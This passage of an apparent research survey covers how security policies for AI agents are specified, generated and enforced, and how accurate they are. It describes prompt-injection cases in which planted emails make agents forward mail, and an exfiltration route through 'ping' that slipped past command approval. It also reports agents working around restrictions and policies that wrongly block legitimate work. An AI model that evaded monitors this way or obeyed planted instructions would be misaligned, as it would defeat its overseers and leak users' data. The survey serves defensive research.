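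Agents make the list harder to complete because nobody knows in advance which documents an agent will read. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), even the relevant contexts may be difficult to identify beforehand, since one instruction can lead to actions in several services at once. Some researchers want to discard the theory, arguing that no settled norms exist yet for what agents do. A single message can also contain several flows that need separate judgements. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, agents let permission for one flow carry over to another in up to 65 percent of cases.

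Even written norms often need interpretation. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests a prompt that tells an agent to think about its readers before it writes. The prompt's examples include that a message to a manager should be professional and minimal, that a family chat should not include medical detail, and that everyone invited to an event can see its description. A monitor can look up who is invited, but to apply the other norms it would have to decide what counts as minimal or medical.

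### When a model decides what to release

A kernel's policy can leave such decisions to a downgrader, the program that reviews material before releasing it. If the downgrader removes the salary column from a table, its exact specification is that the output equals the input without that column. A verifier can then prove that the code does this for every table.

No comparable specification exists for "a summary without anything Ben shouldn't know". The cautious solution is never to release a summary. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a trusted model can summarize a classified document, but the summary is classified too. The agent can save it in a classified file but cannot send it to Ben.

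*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) instead replaces the downgrader with a second language model. This model receives the protected records and the proposed output, and returns "SAFE" only if the two are unrelated in meaning. The code is a single call to the model and would be the same whether the model blocked every secret or released them all, so a proof about the code cannot establish what gets out. The criterion also fits Ben's case badly, because a good summary is always related in meaning to the file it summarizes.

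Other designs reduce the model's role. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may propose a release, but trusted code checks it and lets through only narrow values such as a file path or a time interval. This makes it possible to specify the downgrader again, but it rules out free text, and even a value as narrow as "Desks: 3" can reveal a secret.

*MNC* (2026) has the application's developer list the possible messages in advance, along with a test of whether a message is sufficient for the task and a model of how much it discloses. A good disclosure model for Ben would have to include what he already knows, so writing it raises the original difficulty again. *Agent libOS* (2026) lets a model's judgement block a release or refer it to someone else, but never authorize one. The model's mistakes therefore cannot cause a leak by themselves, but Ben gets his summary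 only if something other than the model authorizes it.

### Systems with no specification to find

The difficulty might lie in the systems rather than in the people who describe them. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that applies formal methods for clients, argues that most systems have no precise and coherent specification to write down. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels are exceptions. Their specifications are mathematically clean, easy to reason about, widely agreed on and stable when the system changes, and each system has a clear boundary. Dana's wishes about her inbox have almost none of these qualities.

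The essay's main example is the PDF format. It has a well-maintained standard, but many real files violate it. Every PDF reader repairs these files in its own way, because users blame the reader when a file won't open. Galois spent several years formalizing the format, but the resulting specification neither matched what existing readers do nor settled what they should do.

When Galois found that a client's system violated its specification, the client might reply that it didn't matter, or that the team had changed that part six months ago. When asked whether a new specification should allow some behaviour, clients often hadn't considered it. The essay concludes that "Even Claude can't tell us what to want", and making proofs easier to produce would not help clients decide either.

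Some supporting evidence comes from a preliminary study by Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed, who gave people and AI agents the same task of designing search-and-rescue drones from informal requirements. *Specification Engineering*, the report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues on a September 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, summarizes the study. The agents' documents were well formed, but the agents committed to details too early and let the meanings of terms drift. Castillo-Effen calls these documents "specifictions". People kept reformulating the problem until its meaning settled. If the requirements had already contained a complete specification, the agents would only have had to translate it.

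"Don't exist" may be too strong. Galois acknowledges that today's easy cases depend on half a century of work, and separation looked simple in 1982 but took researchers decades to define. A specification can also be useful even if it is partial. The essay's example is the Rust compiler's check that a program will not cause memory errors, which doesn't cover anything else about the program.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, supports explicit policies for agents and describes the obstacles to them. A formal policy needs a language with exact meanings and, usually, a fixed list of possible actions. Agents combine tools as they go and visit arbitrary web addresses, so the list is never complete. People also state policies at a different level from the one where a monitor can enforce them. Claude Code, Anthropic's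 coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running "ping", which checks whether another computer responds. Ping first looks up the computer's name, and an attacker could make the agent hide a secret in that name. The rule "don't leak secrets" forbids this, but a list of approved commands may still allow it.

Words like "sensitive" and "harmful" cause a further problem, because their meaning depends on context and formal policy languages cannot express it. Suppose N is Dana's policy in English and P is a formal version. Ideally, for every situation s that can arise and every action a,

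N permits a in s exactly when P permits a in s

If N is "send nothing sensitive to people who shouldn't have it", P can be compared with N for the payroll file. For a message about three desks, N may have no definite answer for P to match. The paper therefore proposes weaker goals for research, such as restricted forms of English that make the comparison reliable and a limit on how far P can diverge from N. It also proposes developing a way to specify what terms like "trusted site" refer to. No general solution exists yet for any of these.

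### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends specification far beyond office work. It proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or puts a limit on the probability that it won't. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this family of designs.

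Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. At level 2, a black-box AI system interprets a specification written in ordinary language. Level 3 consists of handwritten rules for limited properties, like the monitor rules for the office agent. A level 4 specification is written in logic but relies on trained neural networks for some of its concepts. The rule against mailing sensitive data would be level 4 if a trained classifier was used to identify sensitive data.

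They acknowledge that higher levels are difficult. "Never give harmful advice" would require a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. People also disagree about borderline cases of "harm". A measurable substitute may work until a system starts optimizing against it (Goodhart's law). For example, a ban on employees' names might keep the job losses secret until an agent trying to finish its summary writes about "the two people by the window".

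Their remedies include making specifications stricter than necessary and specifying a whole system instead of its parts. For example, engineers can state that a self-driving car must not collide with anything, even if they cannot define what its camera software should recognize as a pedestrian. They also recommend starting with easy cases, such as a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

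Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, raises five objections:

- Proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance lander, but nobody proved that it would land safely on Mars.
- The most serious threats are too complex to model. Misinformation may not even be definable, since a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context.
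- A precise prediction needs data about the starting conditions, and nobody can collect enough of it about, say, a human body.
- AI is likely to help with proofs well before it helps much with modelling and specification.
- A customer cannot easily tell whether a proof describes the machine that is actually in front of them.

The second and fourth objections concern specification most directly. Hatfield-Dodds makes the case more briefly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that a world model and a specification only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

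*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, one could rule out that a virus infects people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a human body. This test is conservative, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. The paper adds that people can inspect explicit specifications, and that AI can help by producing surprising cases that a draft allows. The xv6 project gives some support for AI's usefulness here, since AI agents found gaps in its draft specifications, though people still had to direct them.

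The same reply concedes that the approach does not look promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. It recommends applying it to power grids and supply chains instead. The office agent falls between these cases because its tools and addresses are easy to formalize but the contents of its emails are not.

In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, argues that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they need not verify arbitrary ones. Another participant replies that this works for what a program should do but not for the harm it might cause elsewhere. For example, a program's ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To exclude this, the specification would have to list every way the rest of the world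 can break.

### Narrow bans, policies for each task and human judgement

A deployer can avoid most of these questions by banning operations regardless of their purpose. The rules in *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concern files, network connections and credentials. One rule, which resembles a Dogwood history condition, stops an agent from sending anything over the network once it has read a sensitive file. A rule that ignored the order of events would have to forbid the agent either to read sensitive files or to use the network at all. Another rule lets an agent use a password to log in to a service without ever reading it. Neither rule requires working out what anybody intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that people can explain and analyse such rules, and can tighten them without accidentally permitting something the rules used to forbid.

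Narrow bans block some useful work and fail to prevent some harms. The network rule stops the agent from emailing Ben even a summary that reveals nothing sensitive. It also doesn't protect Dana's inbox, because an agent can delete every message without reading a sensitive file or sending anything.

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, tries to recover the purpose by writing a new policy for each task. A language model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and context that attackers presumably cannot alter, such as the names of folders and colleagues. For each tool, the model writes a condition on its use and a reason for that condition. An ordinary program then enforces the conditions, so text the agent reads later cannot change them.

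One of their examples is a request to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The generated policy forbids deletion and lets the agent send mail only from the user's account, only to company addresses, and only if the subject contains "urgent". This is much closer to the request than a permanent rule could be, but the last condition replaces a judgement about meaning with a search for a word. The policy would block a reply sent under the subject "Server down, please call".

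Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 office tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. The agent completed 12 on average, compared with 14 without any policy and none under a fixed policy that allowed no changes. They also planted an email asking for all messages about security flaws to be forwarded. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, but in that case the policy cannot distinguish a colleague's request from an attacker's.

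A model writes Conseca's policy, so there is no assurance that a person chose it. Conseca guarantees that the agent stays within the generated rules, which depend on how well the model understands the user's preferences. The model must also write them without seeing the untrusted text, so it cannot foresee the steps needed for "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", or for Dana's registration. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Conseca for assuming that the policy generator is safe, and notes that Conseca checks actions one at a time, so a manipulated agent could reach a harmful goal through steps that each look harmless.

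The remaining option is to ask Dana. She knows what she meant by "clean up", and she may remember what Ben has heard about the move. A monitor can require the agent to ask, so that it cannot forget to, as Yue's did. Asking uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and people who face many such questions tend to approve them without much thought. Dana's approval also applies only to the email in front of her. She may not notice what Ben could infer from three desks, and she can't check whether the supplier's page is genuine any better than the monitor can, unless she makes a phone call.

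## How accurately agent policies are written and maintained

A policy can go wrong by permitting an action that it should refuse, or by refusing one that it should permit. *AgentGuardian* (2026) borrows two rates from the study of access control to keep these mistakes apart:

false acceptance rate = wrongly accepted attempts / all illegitimate attempts

false rejection rate = wrongly refused requests / all legitimate requests

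A policy that refuses everything has a false acceptance rate of zero, so that rate means little without the false rejection rate, and vice versa. Many studies of agents instead report how often attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes. Both measures also depend on the language model, which may ignore an attack or fail at a task regardless of the policy.

### What developers already tell their agents

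Developers who use coding agents often keep an instruction file in the project, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent reads before it starts. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 84 of these files from 64 popular public projects. Language models split the files into 2,116 statements and labelled each one, and people checked a sample of 100.

About 64 percent of the statements (1,361) require, forbid or set conditions on the agent's actions. The rest describe the project. Zheng and colleagues sorted the 1,361 rules by what a monitor would have to observe to enforce them.

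| What a monitor would have to observe | Example | Share of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, style or communication, which leave no reliable trace | Explain your reasoning before making changes | 17% |
| The contents of a file | Prefer one way of declaring variables to another | 38% |
| One command, file access or network connection | Never push changes directly to the main branch | 29% |
| Several events, linked by their order or by a flow of data | Run all the tests before committing | 16% |

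83 percent of the rules concern something concrete that a program could observe. ActPlane, which watches an agent's commands from inside the operating system, could in principle enforce the last two groups, 607 rules in total. The rules about order and data flow are a minority, but 81 percent of the projects have at least one. A language that judges each request by itself cannot express these rules.

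Most of the observable rules cannot be enforced as written, however. Only 26 percent name the exact commands, paths or patterns they apply to. Another 64 percent require knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "all the tests". The remaining 9 percent depend on the current task, such as whether the user has approved an update. Among the rules about order and data flow, 95 percent need project or task context. The developers wrote for a reader who would supply this context, and somebody has to add it before a monitor can enforce the rules.

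All of this comes from software projects, where "commit" and "test" have fairly definite meanings. The owner of an office agent might well write more rules about things a monitor cannot observe.

### Rules that compile and rules that are right

An AI agent running GPT-5.5 translated all 607 enforceable rules into ActPlane's language. Every translation compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. The job took 34 minutes and cost about three cents per rule. Zheng and colleagues compare this cost with roughly $11 per rule for a software engineer, a figure estimated from typical pay rather than measured.

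A rule that compiles can still be wrong, so the researchers also tested 38 of the rules in use. For each one, an agent produced two work sessions that complied with the rule, including near misses, and three that broke it. Some of the violations were direct, and others happened inside a script or an innocent-looking file. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the rules without seeing the sessions. The outcome was poor in both directions:

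- *Wrongly permitted:* 28 of the 114 violations, or 25 percent, went uncorrected.
- *Wrongly refused:* the monitor interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant sessions, or 24 percent. Rules that were too broad caused 17 of these.

These counts depend on more than the accuracy of the rules, because the agent could change course after the monitor explained a refusal. When the researchers removed the explanations, wrongful interventions fell to 1, but uncorrected violations rose to 87.

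They then showed the translating model what had happened in the 28 failures and let it revise each rule once. The revised rules gave the right result in 26 of the 28 sessions. They reran only those sessions, so the revised rules may block more legitimate work in others.

Research on ordinary access control, which decides who may open which record, has found similar mistakes. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model that wrote each policy in a single attempt got 62.5 percent of the prohibitions wrong. It often made refusal the default without writing the prohibition itself. In 60 percent of the policies that depended on ownership, it left out the ownership condition, so a rule meant for "the assigned nurse" could apply to any nurse. This model was the baseline for the paper's proposed method, so a more careful procedure would probably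 do better.

After a round of repairs, the policy language's validator accepted 99 to 100 percent of the policies that the models in *Reparo* (2026) wrote. A syntax check like this does not establish that a policy makes the right decisions, so the researchers had to measure that separately.

A record of past decisions may not determine the right rule either. *Generation, Not Selection* (2026) describes a model that reconstructs access rules from a log of requests. In one run, the model recovered eight of nine rules exactly. For the ninth, the log contained 54 permitted requests that fitted both the true rule and a more general one. The model produced the more general rule, which granted a request that the true rule would have refused. Anyone who derives an agent's policy from its past approvals could face the same ambiguity.

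Another model can look for such mistakes. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that a checking model found 94.6 percent of 650 errors planted in access rules. It did less well on real errors. The rules extracted from 714 sentences contained 31 mistakes. The model and a set of fixed checks together found 26 of them and sent 75 sentences to a person for review. The most common real mistake was a failure to record a permission or duty as a rule at all, which left the checking model with nothing to judge.

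### Generated rules in 2025

The first experiments with model-written rules for agents used models that are now well out of date. The scores don't reflect how well current models write such rules, but the mistakes are still instructive.

In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) started with rules they wrote themselves. Their 25 rules for a coding agent flagged 333 programs, 58 of which proved harmless on inspection. For a household robot, handwritten rules stopped every hazardous task in the test but lowered the completion rate for safe tasks from 59 to 54 percent.

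They then asked OpenAI's o1 to write the rules. For the coding agent and the robot, it received a tenth of the cases as examples, and the researchers tested its rules on the rest:

- *Coding agent.* The rules stopped 87 percent of the risky programs. Some of the failures came from rules that were too narrow. For example, a rule might protect only the configuration files named in the examples and ignore similar ones.
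- *Household robot.* The paper gives a precision of 95.56 percent and a recall of 70.96 percent. It also describes the first figure as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is what recall measures, so the two figures do not fit together. If the recall is right, the rules missed 29 percent of the hazards. One rule failed to recognize that a kettle full of wine should not go on a stove. Another was too broad and banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.
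- *Self-driving car.* The rules prevented violations in five of eight traffic scenarios. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tests policies that GPT-4o writes from the user's request and revises as the agent works. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions, these policies reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent. Without the revisions, it fell to 2.5 percent. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3 percent to 3.9 percent, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think a person would also struggle to tell these tools apart without knowing which to trust.

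Progent automatically applies any policy revision that only narrows the agent's permissions and can ask a person about any revision that widens them. Only 6 percent of revisions widened permissions, so a person would have to decide on few of them. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first draft and every widening. In the main experiments, however, the system approved every widening, to represent a careless user. The 6 percent figure does not show how often ordinary users would decide correctly.

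In Tsai and Bagdasarian's tests of Conseca, the agent completed an average of 12.2 of the 20 tasks under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and 12 under Conseca's separate policy for each task. But the fixed policy let the agent forward mail inappropriately, which Conseca blocked. Some of the failures under both came from blocking steps that were convenient but not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it.

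### A solver that looks for gaps

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, combine a model that writes rules with a solver that searches them for mistakes. The procedure runs before the agent goes into use:

1. A language model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, ordinary tasks and records of earlier attacks.
2. The solver looks for a situation r and a decision v that follow from the draft policy P but violate a security requirement A. In symbols, it asks whether some r and v satisfy P(r, v) and not A(r, v).
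3. If it finds such a case, the language model receives it as a counterexample and revises the rules. If no such case exists for any requirement, the rules are ready for an administrator to confirm.

Suppose the office agent is required never to send mail to an address taken from untrusted text. A draft rule might allow any mail to a supplier while the agent is registering Dana's firm. The solver would return a case in which the supplier's address came from a planted instruction, and the model could then add a condition on the address's source.

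The search can be exhaustive because ActGov describes every situation with a finite list of facts. But people have to supply the security requirements, and the solver cannot find a counterexample to a requirement that nobody has written. Some of the facts depend on how a language model interprets text while the agent is working, and the solver does not check that interpretation.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested ActGov and several older systems with newer models. Besides AgentDojo, they used AgentDyn, whose tasks often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions it finds along the way, much as Dana's supplier registration did. The table gives their results for agents running DeepSeek-v4-pro.

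| Policy | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 6.1% | 77% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 76% | 0% | 60% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 82% | 0.8% | 22% | 1.4% |
| CaMeL | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Progent works well on AgentDojo but blocks most legitimate work on AgentDyn. However, the comparison is biased towards ActGov, whose rules came from GPT-5.5 and ten rounds of revision with human review, using half of each benchmark's cases. Each case pairs a task with an attack, and the researchers split the cases by pair rather than by task, so the same task could appear in both the half used to develop the rules and the half used to test them.

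ActGov's rules also worked badly on unfamiliar tasks. The agent completed only 10 percent of AgentDyn's tasks with rules developed on AgentDojo, and 22 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with rules developed on AgentDyn. No attack succeeded in either test, because the rules blocked almost anything new.

Without human review, and with fewer rounds and examples, the agent completed 53 percent of AgentDyn's tasks under rules written by DeepSeek-v4-pro and about 30 percent under rules written by two weaker models. The attack rate stayed at or below 0.7 percent for all three, so the harm from using a weaker model to write the rules was almost entirely wrongful refusals.

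These attack rates are weak evidence of how often policies permit calls they should block. Only about 24 of AgentDyn's 280 test attacks succeeded even without a policy. In the other cases, the agent may never have attempted the harmful call, so the results don't show whether the policy would have stopped it.

### Tests that report both kinds of mistake

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether, which traces what an agent's commands do, on two coding benchmarks. They used a single policy and changed only the labels on sensitive files. Tether stopped every attack whose actions it could trace. That result excludes attacks that go through databases or background processes, and attacks that break no data-flow rule. Tether also refused 2.3 percent of the harmless sessions on one benchmark and 5.0 percent on the other.

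ActPlane's developers ran a broader test on 361 workplace tasks that could lead an agent to do something unsafe, such as leaking a password. GPT-5.5 wrote a policy for each task from the task's description alone. The agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks without policies, and in 28 of those with them. The policies also interfered in 16 percent of the tasks in which the agent had behaved safely without them. The descriptions often name the dangerous action, which makes it easier to forbid than one requested later in someone's email.

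In some of the 28 failures, the policy covered the harmful effect but the agent caused it another way, such as through a database inside a service that the monitor could not observe. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had worked around restrictions instead of stopping, which suggests that a rule that blocks one path often does not cover others.

### When a more generous rule breaks a task

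A correct policy may need changing when the firm buys a new tool or raises a limit. Shivakumar and colleagues studied such changes with Agenra, whose permissions can run out. Widening a permission can break a task, as with the permissions to delete two drafts, because an early call may use up the permission a later call needs.

In an example from digital music licences, extending a licence for one song to cover a second raised the number of possible sequences of up to two plays from 11 to 15, but one of the original 11 was no longer possible. A test that played each song once, on its own, would not reveal the loss.

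To test their checker, the researchers wrote 51 revisions of permission lists, including all 24 orderings of a four-permission list and changes to limits, resources and arguments. A separate program explored every sequence of calls that each policy allowed. It found that 21 revisions preserved every workflow and 30 broke at least one. The checker certified all 21 and none of the 30.

In 16 of the 21 cases, the form of the change was enough, such as when someone had only raised a limit. The other five required comparing the old and new permissions in more detail. Two of those five preserved every workflow but made the policy unsafe. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the revisions themselves and do not regard them as a representative sample.

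They also made 67 small, systematic changes to policies and analysed the effects:

- 5 allowed something forbidden.
- 22 prevented useful work.
- 2 did both.
- 31 left the results of the analysis unchanged.
- 7 produced invalid policies.

Among these changes, mistakes that block work were much more common than mistakes that permit harm.

One revision came from a real product, the open-source app builder Dyad, which raised its agent's limit on free messages from five to ten. The checker certified the change. But when the researchers compared their formal version with Dyad's code, they found that the formal version omitted two details, even though the policy is little more than one number. Dyad refunds failed messages and resets the count after a period.

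### What people permit

Users sometimes give permission in a form that the policy does not account for. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) analyses 22 runs in which a system for checking agents raised a false alarm. In 15 of them, the user had named an acceptable recipient in ordinary text, but the list of approved recipients did not use that text. In the other seven, the policy was ambiguous. For example, it was unclear whether a user's request to post on a website gave the agent permission to post on every page of the site.

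*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked 205 users about data access in short scenarios and used the answers to design a preliminary model that predicts their decisions. Such a model could reduce how often an agent asks its user for permission, but people may decide differently when an agent is waiting than when they imagine the situation.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recorded the decisions of 113 participants with no professional background in software. In a simulation, each participant supervised an agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the participant had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and in a second group a model reviewed the actions. The third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds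 of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

The standing rules gave the least protection. The third group wrote 140 rules, so at four each it had 35 members. Together they faced 245 excessive actions and let 148 through, or 60 percent. The group that judged every action blocked 20 percentage points more, and the model's reviews blocked 14.5 points more. The standing rules reduced the average number of questions from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent writing the rules.

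Only 15 of the 148 wrongly permitted actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants approved the other 133 when asked. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", so most participants had postponed the decision instead of specifying it.

Yan's figures are an imperfect measure of error. The three arrangements differed in several ways, so the study does not show why the third did worst. Participants risked no real money or files, and an action outside the task may have seemed helpful to them. The figures still suggest that asking the user is a poor substitute for a rule when the user is unsure what the rule should be.

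A system like the third group's also needs labels describing what each tool does. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 label 100 tools from their names, descriptions and inputs, and compared its labels with those of three people. The model identified the main kind of action for 90 percent of the tools, but the complete set of actions for only 69 percent. Its labels for the sensitivity of the data matched in 78 percent of cases. The sample deliberately included difficult tools, and the people agreed well with each other. But nobody ran the tools, so both sets of labels could repeat a mistake in a tool's description.

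### Hours and faults that nobody has counted

Many of these results come from researchers who tested policies they had written themselves, often on benchmarks with a small, fixed set of tools. Kravchenko and colleagues, for example, ran 6,600 test sessions with APPA on two benchmarks, one of them their own. The agent completed between 64 and 91 percent of its tasks, and no attack succeeded in the 1,320 sessions that tested the protected agent. People who know the test when they write a policy can anticipate what the policy will need to cover, and the drop in ActGov's results on unfamiliar tasks suggests how much that may matter. Tsai and Bagdasarian, who made up their 20 tasks, say that a proper evaluation would need data from agents in real use.

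Comparing agent policies with separation kernels would require measuring person-hours per policy and faults per rule. Both are at least roughly known for seL4. Its 4,900-line abstract specification took about four person-months, and proving the refinement led to about 250 bug-related changes to the specifications. For agent policies, the nearest equivalents are an estimated cost of $11 per rule and, from ordinary access control, 31 mistakes in 714 sentences.

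A useful study would follow a firm like Dana's for several months. It would record the time people spend on rules, tool contracts and labels, including later revisions. It would also have to examine a sample of the actions the monitor allowed, since those it should have blocked are easy to miss.
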